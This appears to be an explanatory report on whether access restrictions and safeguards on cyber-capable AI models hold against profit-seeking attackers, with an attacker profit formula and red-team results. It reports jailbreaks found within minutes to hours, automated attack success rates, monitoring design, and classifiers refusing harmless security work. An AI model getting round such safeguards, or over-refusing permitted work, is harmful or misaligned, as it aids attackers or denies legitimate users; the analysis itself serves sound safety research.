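# Can access restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities hold against well-funded adversaries who want money?

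## What is restricted, who wants it, and what it means for a restriction to hold

Access restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) limit who can use a capability or what a model will do for its users. Developers apply them to capabilities that could cause serious harm if misused, especially finding and exploiting software flaws and doing certain kinds of biological research. These capabilities also have ordinary, valuable uses. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang both want to know where the hospital's software is weak, and both would pay to find out. Restricted capabilities therefore have a market price, and some of the people denied access have the money and motive to try to get around the restrictions.

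### The case for restricting access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made the original argument for restricting access to a model instead of publishing it. A model is a file that anyone can copy, but people can use it without having the file. A developer who publishes the file cannot limit the model to good uses, because anyone who knows enough to run it can do whatever they like with it, and the developer cannot take the file back. A developer who keeps the file on a server and lets people use the model remotely can choose the users, refuse some requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane added that these controls on use need a second set of controls to stop users from altering the model or building their own copy.

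In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell examine when the benefits of such limits outweigh the drawbacks. They consider restriction fairly blunt because it limits the capability itself, which hinders good uses as well as bad ones. Where possible, they would rather limit the damage afterwards or punish the offender. They think restriction is most justified when the harm is especially large, other remedies do too little on their own, and the developer can target the restriction narrowly. Restrictions on software exploitation are hard to target narrowly because an attacker and a defender may type the same request.

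### How users reach a model, and where developers can stop them

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may download these "open-weight" models. The companies with the strongest models keep the weights on servers and sell access to the models. Customers open an account and send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests. Many businesses instead get access through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

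Vetted access, meaning use of a model or feature reserved for approved people or organisations, is the outermost layer of restriction. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), run by the company that develops the Claude models, is a fairly typical scheme. Applicants describe their organisation and their security work, and attest to the security controls they have in place. Those who buy Claude through a cloud provider must also link that account to their verified identity. Anthropic places successful applicants in one of three tiers:

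- Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals, for work such as incident response and malware analysis;
- Red Team Access, which Anthropic intends for authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences; and
- Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews every new organisation in depth together with the US government.

The company may reject an applicant because it cannot confirm who they are, or because it sees a risk that someone will divert the capability or that a government will compel access to it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* set out a similar scheme in February 2026. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in a standard version, a version with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and the most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which came with stronger checks on the user.

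Regional bans restrict access by location and ownership. Anthropic does not sell to China and certain other regions. Companies from these regions had been gaining access through foreign subsidiaries, so Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company more than half owned by firms headquartered in a barred region, wherever it operates. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, but the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that some people there reach ChatGPT and Claude through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

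Once a user has an account, the remaining protection comes from safeguards, which are measures that stop account holders from getting harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" blocks some legitimate work, but it also means that a slightly inaccurate classifier still catches most of the dangerous requests.

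A jailbreak is a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor one unblocks only what falls within the safety margin, and a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks, so an attacker who finds one does not need a new jailbreak for each task in that class.

Monitoring is also a safeguard, but it works over a longer period. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default so that its staff can look for attacks spread across many requests. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more often when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A developer can also give users no direct access to the model. Customers of the scanning product described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity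 capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) submit their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot ask the model for an attack.

All of these restrictions depend on the weights staying secret, since a thief who copies them can run the model without the other protections. OpenAI encrypts its checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, partly for this reason. Export law is a less direct protection and mostly governs hardware, although the US government briefly applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for such chips in data centres that provide significant computing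 power to companies from China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. This makes it harder for those companies to build or run a strong model of their own, but it does little to stop a person with a stolen password.

### One model, two products

Anthropic combined the layers in its 2026 releases. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and declined to put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million received, through Anthropic's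 own API or any of three cloud providers.

When a company calls its product too dangerous to sell, it also advertises the product. The independent software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, raised this suspicion on the day of the launch but set it aside, partly because of a test on the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

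Demand from legitimate users was strong. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access, the US news outlet Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, and each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

A week later, Anthropic changed the design and released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on a stronger model's answers). When a classifier fires, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted.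 For approved biologists, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

In April and May an outsider needed an approved organisation's account to send requests to Mythos Preview. From 9 June ordinary customers could send requests to a model of the same class, and only safeguards kept them from its restricted abilities. Outsiders could also still use the account of one of some 200 approved organisations. The two products cost the same, $10 and $50 per million tokens, so any extra an outsider would pay for Mythos reflects the restriction and not the list price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of the November versions, again describes one model under two names at one price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on public sale since September, also blocks the writing of exploits, though the company plans to open more advanced work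 to trusted users, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

Access restrictions also harm defenders. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told the trade site Help Net Security (*Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*) that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry".

### Who wants in

Criminal groups want the capability itself, so they can break into companies and then steal or extort. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it singled out people who could profit from cyberattacks as likely to work at getting around its safeguards. The company has estimated that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, but that figure is for victims' losses, and criminals presumably earn much less.

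Resellers sell access to a model through accounts the developer has not approved for that use. They need no interest in hacking, because they profit from the difference between what an account costs and what a customer who is in a barred country or has failed vetting will pay. Rival companies want answers in bulk for distillation, and Anthropic says it has already identified large-scale attempts to get them. Paid insiders sell what their jobs let them reach. They may work for the developer, a cloud provider or an approved partner, so each expansion of a vetted programme adds to their number. The experts consulted by the US research organisation RAND about the theft of model weights disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

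RAND also produced a scale of attackers, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
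| Leading state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are in the same $1 million band as the syndicates. They have much less money, but they already have access. The scale describes theft of weights and research secrets, and a jailbreak may take far fewer resources. The scale may also understate the threat from rival companies, which could save much more than $1 million in research by copying a leading model.

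Profit-seekers and other adversaries can have similar budgets but respond differently to a better safeguard. A crime syndicate and a well-resourced terrorist group, for example, are in the same row of the table. The syndicate compares the cost of a bypass with the income it expects. If the cost rises too far, it will switch to a weaker model or an older method, and if the expected income rises, it will find more money to spend. The terrorist group isn't seeking profit, so a more expensive bypass stops it only when it lacks the money or skills to continue. Most hobbyists give up early, but if one of them publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can use it for free. States are the most patient, and their next attack is often cheap because they have already paid for the staff and tools.

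Some attackers belong in two groups because they want money and have a state's patience. The US government blames North Korean state hackers for large thefts of cryptocurrency, and RAND cites estimates that the country spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

### Three standards for "holding"

The strictest standard is exclusion, which means nobody gets through. Repeated attempts make this standard very hard to meet. RAND's experts rated the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND pointed out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% chance per attempt, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. For safeguards, Anthropic considers it "likely impossible to completely prevent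 universal jailbreaks". Exclusion is still the natural standard for model weights, because a single theft can't be undone.

A restriction meets the cost standard when an attacker can't expect to break even, because bypassing it costs more than the bypass would earn. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 is similar. The company wants the remaining jailbreaks to be "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Whether a restriction meets the standard depends on the attacker, since a safeguard that makes petty fraud unprofitable may leave a large extortion scheme very profitable. It also depends on the alternatives, since a bypass earns the attacker nothing extra if a freely available model can do the same job. For this reason, Anthropic's draft method grades jailbreaks partly by how far they take the user beyond existing tools. The other criteria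 are how many tasks a jailbreak works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it.

Under the time standard, a restriction holds if it lasts until defences are ready, even though it will eventually end. Whether it lasts long enough depends on lead time, the period between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its availability without restriction. Anthropic has described Project Glasswing in these terms, as giving defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws. After a flaw is found, someone must verify it, write the patch and get it installed, and Anthropic reported in June that this later work had become the bottleneck. The window can also close without anyone bypassing the restriction, if another developer reaches the same level of capability and releases its model without safeguards. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to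 have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, which puts the deadline for defences between December 2026 and June 2027.

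## The economic argument: when a bypass pays

The economic argument against access restrictions is that if a capability is valuable enough, some attacker can expect to profit from a bypass. A bypass is any way past the restriction, such as a jailbreak or a borrowed account. The argument has three steps, all of which predate the AI models they now apply to.

### Motive, asymmetry and resale

People keep trying to bypass access restrictions because the capability is worth money. Becker (1968) proposed in *Crime and Punishment* that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, and need not have an unusual psychology. Fixing one bypass changes neither the value of the capability nor the number of people who want it, so the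 next attempt is about as attractive as the last unless it has also become more expensive or riskier for the attacker.

Defenders have to stop every attempt, while an attacker needs one success. The computer scientist Ross Anderson put numbers on this asymmetry. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours, on average, to hit. An attacker called Paddy tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. A defender called Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. At those rates Brian finds about 10,000 bugs in the first year, yet the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is only about 1%. (Anderson's text has 100,000 bugs and 10%, a slip that makes Brian's position look ten times better than it is.)

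Anderson also considered ways to reduce Paddy's advantage. If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers or a grey market where he can swap discoveries. A single fix may remove a large family of bugs. Or the designers can make the critical part of the system so small that they can find all its bugs. The single fix has a fairly close counterpart in AI safeguards, since retraining a classifier may block many related jailbreaks at once. Shrinking the critical part is much harder with a model that accepts any text. The developer of a hosted model has one advantage over Brian, because someone looking for a jailbreak usually has to send the failed attempts to the developer's servers, whereas Paddy could test his own copy of the program in private.

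A successful attacker can also sell the result. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson noted that the first copy of a software package may cost millions and later copies very little. Like software, a written jailbreak can be copied for very little, and a hundred people can use it without using it up. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), Schechter and Smith argued that when many organisations install the same software, comparing the cost of an attack with what a thief could take from one of them understates the danger, because the thief can take from all of them. They also observed that a thief can open a way into the victims' systems and sell it to the highest bidder instead of stealing anything himself.

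### The profit formula

These steps show why attempts are likely, but not whether they pay. For that, the attacker has to compare income with costs:

Expected profit = *p* · *v* · *n* · *T* − *C* − *q* · *S*

| Term | Meaning | What a defender can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the search for a bypass succeeds | Add safeguards that fail in different ways |
| *v* | Weekly income per user, after running costs | Limit use per account; repair likely victims' software |
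| *n* | Number of users | Verify identities; detect shared accounts |
| *T* | Weeks until the developer fixes the bypass | Monitor use; reward people who report bypasses; fix faster |
| *C* | Cost of the search | Close accounts that show signs of testing the safeguards |
| *q* | Chance of punishment | Keep records and help investigators |
| *S* | Loss if punished | Very little, since courts and legislators decide most of it |

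As an invented example, let *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so that the search always succeeds and nobody faces punishment, and let the search cost $50,000. A single user who earns $2,000 a week from the bypass breaks even after 25 weeks. If the finder instead rents it to 100 buyers at $200 a week each, the finder earns $20,000 a week and breaks even after two and a half weeks. If the developer fixes the bypass after one week, the finder has collected $20,000 and loses $30,000.

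Assuming that every search for a bypass succeeds overstates the attacker's profit. If only one search in ten succeeds, the seller with 100 buyers needs the bypass to last 25 weeks to break even, because its revenue must also cover the cost of nine failed searches.

The closest earlier measure to *C* is the "cost to break", which Schechter (2002) defined in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in a system. Because the definition covers anyone, a safeguard that would take most people a year to break is only as strong as the cost for the cheapest expert. Schechter suggested that a system costing at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. A footnote adds the condition that the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. In the formula above, *n* and *T* represent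 that spreading, which is why a high search cost is weak protection for a product that thousands of people could misuse for months.

Schechter also had a way to measure the cost. A company offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the system costs at least the reward, because anyone who could do it for less would have taken the money. A single paid report on a rival's system sets an upper limit, since a criminal could have bought the same flaw at the same price. The lower limit is less reliable because it holds only if capable people hear of the offer, trust it and don't have a better one from a criminal. Tests of AI safeguards now produce estimates of this kind in hours and dollars, but the $50,000 above did not come from such a test.

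### What a defender gains from each change

Faster detection has an unusually simple effect. Schechter and Smith modelled a thief who uses one secret exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) against victim after victim until someone notices how he gets in. If all the victims are alike, then:

Value of the exploit = (expected loot per theft − expected fine per theft) ÷ chance that a theft exposes the exploit

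If each theft has a 10% chance of exposing the exploit, the thief can expect to use it ten times. At 20%, he can expect to use it five times. Doubling the chance of exposure halves what the exploit is worth, even if the defenders never catch him and never stop an attack they haven't seen before. Halving the chance that each theft succeeds cuts the exploit's value by at least half, and by more if he also risks a fine, because his expected takings shrink while the expected fine stays the same.

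The same reasoning gives a developer a target for *T*. If the developer has a fixed chance each week of finding and fixing the bypass in the example, the bypass's expected life in weeks is one divided by that chance. The seller with 100 buyers makes a profit only if the weekly chance is below 40%, and the single user only if it is below 4%.

So far the example has treated *n* and *T* as independent, which overstates the seller's profit. Buyers talk, share the method and make clumsy requests, and one of them may work for the developer. Suppose that each user has a 1% chance per week of exposing the bypass. A single user can expect 100 weeks of use, an income of $200,000 and a profit of $150,000. With 100 buyers, the chance that at least one of them exposes the bypass in a given week is about 63%. The bypass lasts about 1.6 weeks on average, so the seller takes in about $31,500 and loses about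 $18,500. Under these assumptions, monitoring makes selling the bypass unprofitable but has little effect on a careful user who tells nobody. An active market in short-lived jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that all jailbreaks are short-lived.

A seller can respond by serving everyone at once, before the fix arrives. Schechter and Smith call the equivalent "parallel" theft, in which a thief automates an exploit and hits many victims together. But the thief can't tailor an automated attack to each victim, a wrong assumption built into the tool may give him away, and many break-ins at once are easier to spot than a few at a time. Each extra victim also adds to the risk that he loses everything he has stolen. If all victims hold equal loot and each adds one percentage point to that risk, Schechter and Smith's model implies that the thief does best by stopping at 50 victims, when the risk is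 50%.

Punishment could in principle substitute for detection. If the seller in the original example kept 100 buyers for ten weeks, the profit would be $150,000. A penalty as bad for the offender as losing $1 million would cancel that profit if it had a 15% chance of being imposed. At a 1% chance, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing $15 million. The two are equivalent for an offender who cares only about the average outcome. Becker showed that offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, and he cited studies of seven kinds of serious crime in the United States that usually found this pattern. Those studies are from the 1960s and don't involve computers, but the implication for access restrictions is fairly robust. Long sentences achieve little against people whom the police can't identify, or who live where the police won't arrest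 them.

Secrecy about the defences helps too. Schechter and Smith expected custom-built security tools to work best, because a thief can buy a packaged tool and practise against it. Anyone with an account can likewise practise against a safeguard on a publicly sold model, but monitoring that users can't observe is harder to practise against. Delayed checks on accounts may therefore work better than their slowness suggests, at least against people who intend to use a bypass for a long time.

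Whoever pays for safeguards may not be the one who benefits from them. This mismatch was Anderson's main subject. When a customer in the United States disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who had almost no way to meet it, and the banks grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. An AI developer loses revenue whenever a safeguard turns away a legitimate customer, but when a safeguard lets an attacker through, most of the damage falls on others, such as a hospital or a manufacturer. A developer that considered only its own finances would probably stop improving its safeguards too early.

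### Fixes, redesigns and a threshold

The example ended with a fix, but an attacker may be able to alter a blocked bypass and carry on. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models this situation with a regulator and a firm. The regulator chooses how much to invest in detection, and the firm chooses whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and penalises it, the firm can stop or pay to redesign the harmful conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again.

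When penalties are capped, the game can settle into one of three patterns: the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator first recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely. AI-assisted monitoring can move the firm from endless redesign to stopping at first recognition, but only once the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring can add cases to handle without reducing harm.

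To see how this can happen with the earlier numbers, suppose that the seller can restore the bypass after each fix for $15,000, instead of the original $50,000, and that the 100 buyers wait for the new version. If the developer fixes the bypass every week, each new version brings in $20,000, for a profit of $5,000. The seller, who was $30,000 down after the first week, breaks even after six more versions, so the weekly fixes have only delayed the profits. If the developer takes six days instead of seven, each version still brings in about $17,100, so the seller carries on. Over six weeks, the developer now makes seven fixes instead of six, and the buyers lose hardly any more access. If the developer fixes each version in less than five and a quarter days, the next one costs more than it earns and the seller should stop.

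Jin and colleagues add that the threshold rises if the firm uses AI to make redesign cheaper. This could plausibly happen with jailbreaks, since attackers can automate part of their search. In the model, people also review what the AI flags. When reviewers are scarce, the share of false alarms matters as much as the intensity of detection, because every false alarm takes time from a real case. This problem is acute for AI developers if they deliberately set their classifiers to flag many harmless requests.

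This is a theoretical model without data, and it concerns a firm that a regulator can find and penalise repeatedly. A banned jailbreaker may open another account, so the penalty for each detection can be close to the price of an account, which should make deterrence harder than in the model. But unlike the regulator in the model, who has to wait for a violation, a developer can raise the cost of redesign in advance by retraining its safeguards against variants nobody has tried yet.

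### The size of the prize

The $2,000 a week in the example is invented, so it should be compared with real incomes. Ransomware gangs lock up or steal a victim's data and demand payment. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis traced about $1.25 billion in such payments in 2023 and more than $800 million in 2024. The 2024 total works out to about $15 million a week across the whole trade. A bypass that increased the trade's income by 1% would bring in about $150,000 a week, three times the $50,000 search cost in the example. No single seller could collect all of that, and the gangs have expenses, but an industry of this size could clearly afford the search.

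An attacker could also sell the software flaws a capable model finds instead of using them. Crowdfense, a company that buys previously unknown flaws, advertised $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a working attack on an iPhone. One sale at the bottom of that range would pay for a hundred searches at $50,000 each. But such prices apply to rare attacks on extremely well-defended products, and most flaws sell for far less or not at all. The high prices also reflect scarcity, so they should fall if restricted models make good exploits plentiful, which would weaken the incentive to bypass the restrictions.

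The best public evidence of how much a model can do for an attacker once its safeguards are bypassed comes from a test published in December 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. The models had to gain control of the fictional company's research systems without human help. The institute, a UK government body, had consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's computer security authority. It built the network with stronger security controls than its earlier ones and did not plant an attack route for the models to find.

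GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost and duration of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took a little over five hours and cost an estimated $50.

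These sums are small compared with those in the example. The $50,000 the attacker spent on the search would buy almost 300 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, and one run a week would take about 8% of a $2,000 weekly income. Nearly all of the cost of misusing such a model would come from gaining access to it. This makes the restriction more important, because the cost of running the model would deter very few criminals on its own.

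The test is weaker evidence about income. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result helps show what a bypass would be worth, but not how hard it is to find one. The network ran automated protection, but no security team was watching for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Zorz adds that the institute had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, that the systems lacked the latest security updates, and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The models also didn't have to do any of the things that turn a break-in into money, such as staying hidden, finding data worth a ransom and getting paid. However, better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, and the institute regards them as "a floor,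 not a ceiling", as Thesis9 reports.

### When attackers leave a valuable target alone

Most internet users come to no apparent harm each year despite careless habits, which suggests that not every profitable-looking weakness attracts an attack. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that someone who attacks a large population has to make a profit on average over all the targets, not just on the few who turn out to be easy. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) extends this argument to financially motivated crime against two billion internet users. Because these attackers have limited gains and real costs, they need either methods whose costs stay low as the number of targets grows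 or a cheap way to pick out the targets worth attacking.

This weakens the claim that an attacker needs only one success. One success is enough to get past a model's safeguards, because a universal jailbreak works again for the next request, but to make money the attacker still has to find victims who will pay. At $168 a run, random attacks on households that yield $2,000 each would have to succeed more than 8% of the time to cover the computing bill alone. If the victims are companies that pay a $1 million ransom, one success in about 6,000 runs covers it. Herley's argument therefore holds much better for households than for companies, and ransomware gangs that choose their victims one at a time have never depended on mass attacks.

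Cheap AI also weakens this economic protection. The dog's-name attack fails because researching each target costs more than it returns, but a model can do that research. If the cost per target falls far enough, attacks that were unprofitable in 2011 could become worthwhile. Many of them would hardly require a restricted model, since unrestricted ones can already search public records and write convincing messages.

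Competition among attackers also lowers the reward. In a footnote on theft, Becker remarked that if the trade is competitive, the thieves' takings will roughly equal the value of their time and equipment plus compensation for their risks. Thieves can therefore take a large amount in total while each makes a poor living. Becker concluded that offenders who like risk will accept less, on average, than they could earn in safer legal work. Jailbreak sellers have an additional problem because their product is information. Anderson noted that pure price competition pushes the price of an information good towards the cost of another copy, which is nearly zero. A buyer who pays $200 for a week's access can copy the method and undercut the seller the following week. Sellers can protect themselves by renting out a service and keeping the method secret, but a rival who finds the same jailbreak will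 still drive the price down.

Low prices for bypasses discourage people from searching for them, which helps the developer until someone finds one. After that, low prices do harm, because people who could never have paid for the search can afford to buy the bypass. The formula includes only the finder's profit, so it can show a loss for a jailbreak that goes on to cause a great deal of damage. The finder may have expected that loss and gone ahead anyway, for reputation or out of curiosity.

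Cheaper substitutes are probably an attacker's strongest reason not to bypass a restriction. In Becker's model, an offender compares an offence with the next best use of the same time and money, so *v* should include only the income the bypass adds. If the single user in the example could already earn $1,800 a week with a freely available model, the bypass adds $200, and the break-even point moves from 25 weeks to 250. That is nearly five years, longer than most criminals would wait or most bypasses would last.

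How far this holds depends on the gap between the restricted models and the best open-weight ones. In 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lagged the leading ones by 6 to 10 months in cyber skills, and it later measured a smaller gap. It cautioned that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A restriction is most worth attacking right after such a jump, when no substitute comes close. As substitutes catch up, attackers lose interest in bypassing the restriction, but by then it also protects much less.

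## Tests of safeguards: how much time and money a bypass takes

An attacker's profit from a bypass depends partly on how much time and money it takes to find. Several organisations have measured this by attacking models themselves and recording the hours or dollars they spent. Their results range from finding a universal jailbreak in ten minutes to finding none in about 1,000 hours of work.

### Two years of attacks by the UK institute

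The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) has the best figures for 2025. The institute's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, posed as malicious users and looked for universal jailbreaks that would make a model answer forbidden questions about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. The team found one for every system it tested.

Bypassing safeguards had become harder, though. The institute compared two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older model, which then complied with 98% of harmful biological requests. For the newer model, an expert spent more than seven hours developing a new attack, after which the model complied with 89%. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. It also cautioned that a model may comply with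 a request and still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

Three other comparisons show how uneven the progress was:

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (both models attacked on biological misuse) | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Subject (same model) | 10 minutes for a non-biological request | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed one |

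Few attackers who want money are trying to make a pathogen, so the 10 minutes it took to bypass safeguards on a non-biological request is probably more relevant to them than the seven hours for a biological one. Developers had concentrated their safeguards on biological weapons. The AI Security Institute pointed out that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to restrict without turning away legitimate customers. Software exploitation has many harmless uses, so it may be harder to restrict.

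The institute credits these gains to investment in safeguards rather than to the models' growing capability. It had run a public competition with the security company Gray Swan in which people attacked models from six developers. It then compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA, a standard test of capability. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the red team, described a slight positive trend between capability and robustness that was far too small to explain a fortyfold increase in attack time. He attributed the increase to separate classifiers and extra training. The correlation alone is fairly weak evidence, because it covers a limited set of models and attacks. The gap between 10 minutes and 5 hours for a single model is stronger evidence, because only the protection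 differed between the two tests.

Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the tester's skill, and his team had been practising for two years. Each time defenders improved, he said, the team developed more sophisticated attacks. He thought the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that took an expert seven hours to break in 2025 might therefore take less time now if its developer hasn't changed it.

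By spring 2026, at least one developer's cyber safeguards also took hours to break. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is longer than the 10 minutes for a non-biological request in 2025, although the models and requests were different. The institute had still found major gaps in every leading model it had tested.

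### Fable 5 before and after its launch

Claude Fable 5 was a harder test of cyber safeguards because it was a Mythos-class model sold to the public. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (2026) concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

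Anthropic's testing included bug bounties, which reward outsiders for the flaws they find. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* set out the results of these and the other outside tests:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on a specific task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
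| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreak methods | No help with attack planning, exploits or evading defences from any single message |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | A working attack on one Firefox flaw; no universal jailbreak |
| AI Security Institute | About two days | Answers to single questions within hours, then some multi-step work; no complete long attack |

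10a Labs and Trajectory Labs tested Fable's safeguards on an older model, Opus 4.8, rather than on Fable 5, the model that went on sale. Anthropic said that the version of the safeguards that Trajectory Labs attacked was also an earlier one. These two results are evidence about the safeguards, but not about how much a successful attacker could do with Fable 5.

The institute did test the final version. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to tasks in which the model takes several steps and uses tools, but it had not got the model to complete a long attack. The institute called these results interim because the testing window was compressed and it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task. It said the times don't measure the safeguards' relative strength and warned against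 comparing them directly with its other tests, so the two days here and the earlier seven hours don't show a trend. The result does suggest that a specialist team can find in a few hours what bounty hunters missed in 1,000 hours of work.

Anthropic also ran automated attacks on the safeguards. Each attempt could use up to 400 exchanges and go back a step after each block. According to SC Media, these attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote computer. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the system it was about to sell.

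Anthropic achieved these results partly by blocking a lot of harmless work. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model refused even to read a blog post if it touched on security. Another researcher said that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. If Anthropic relaxes the classifiers to satisfy such customers, the test results may no longer apply.

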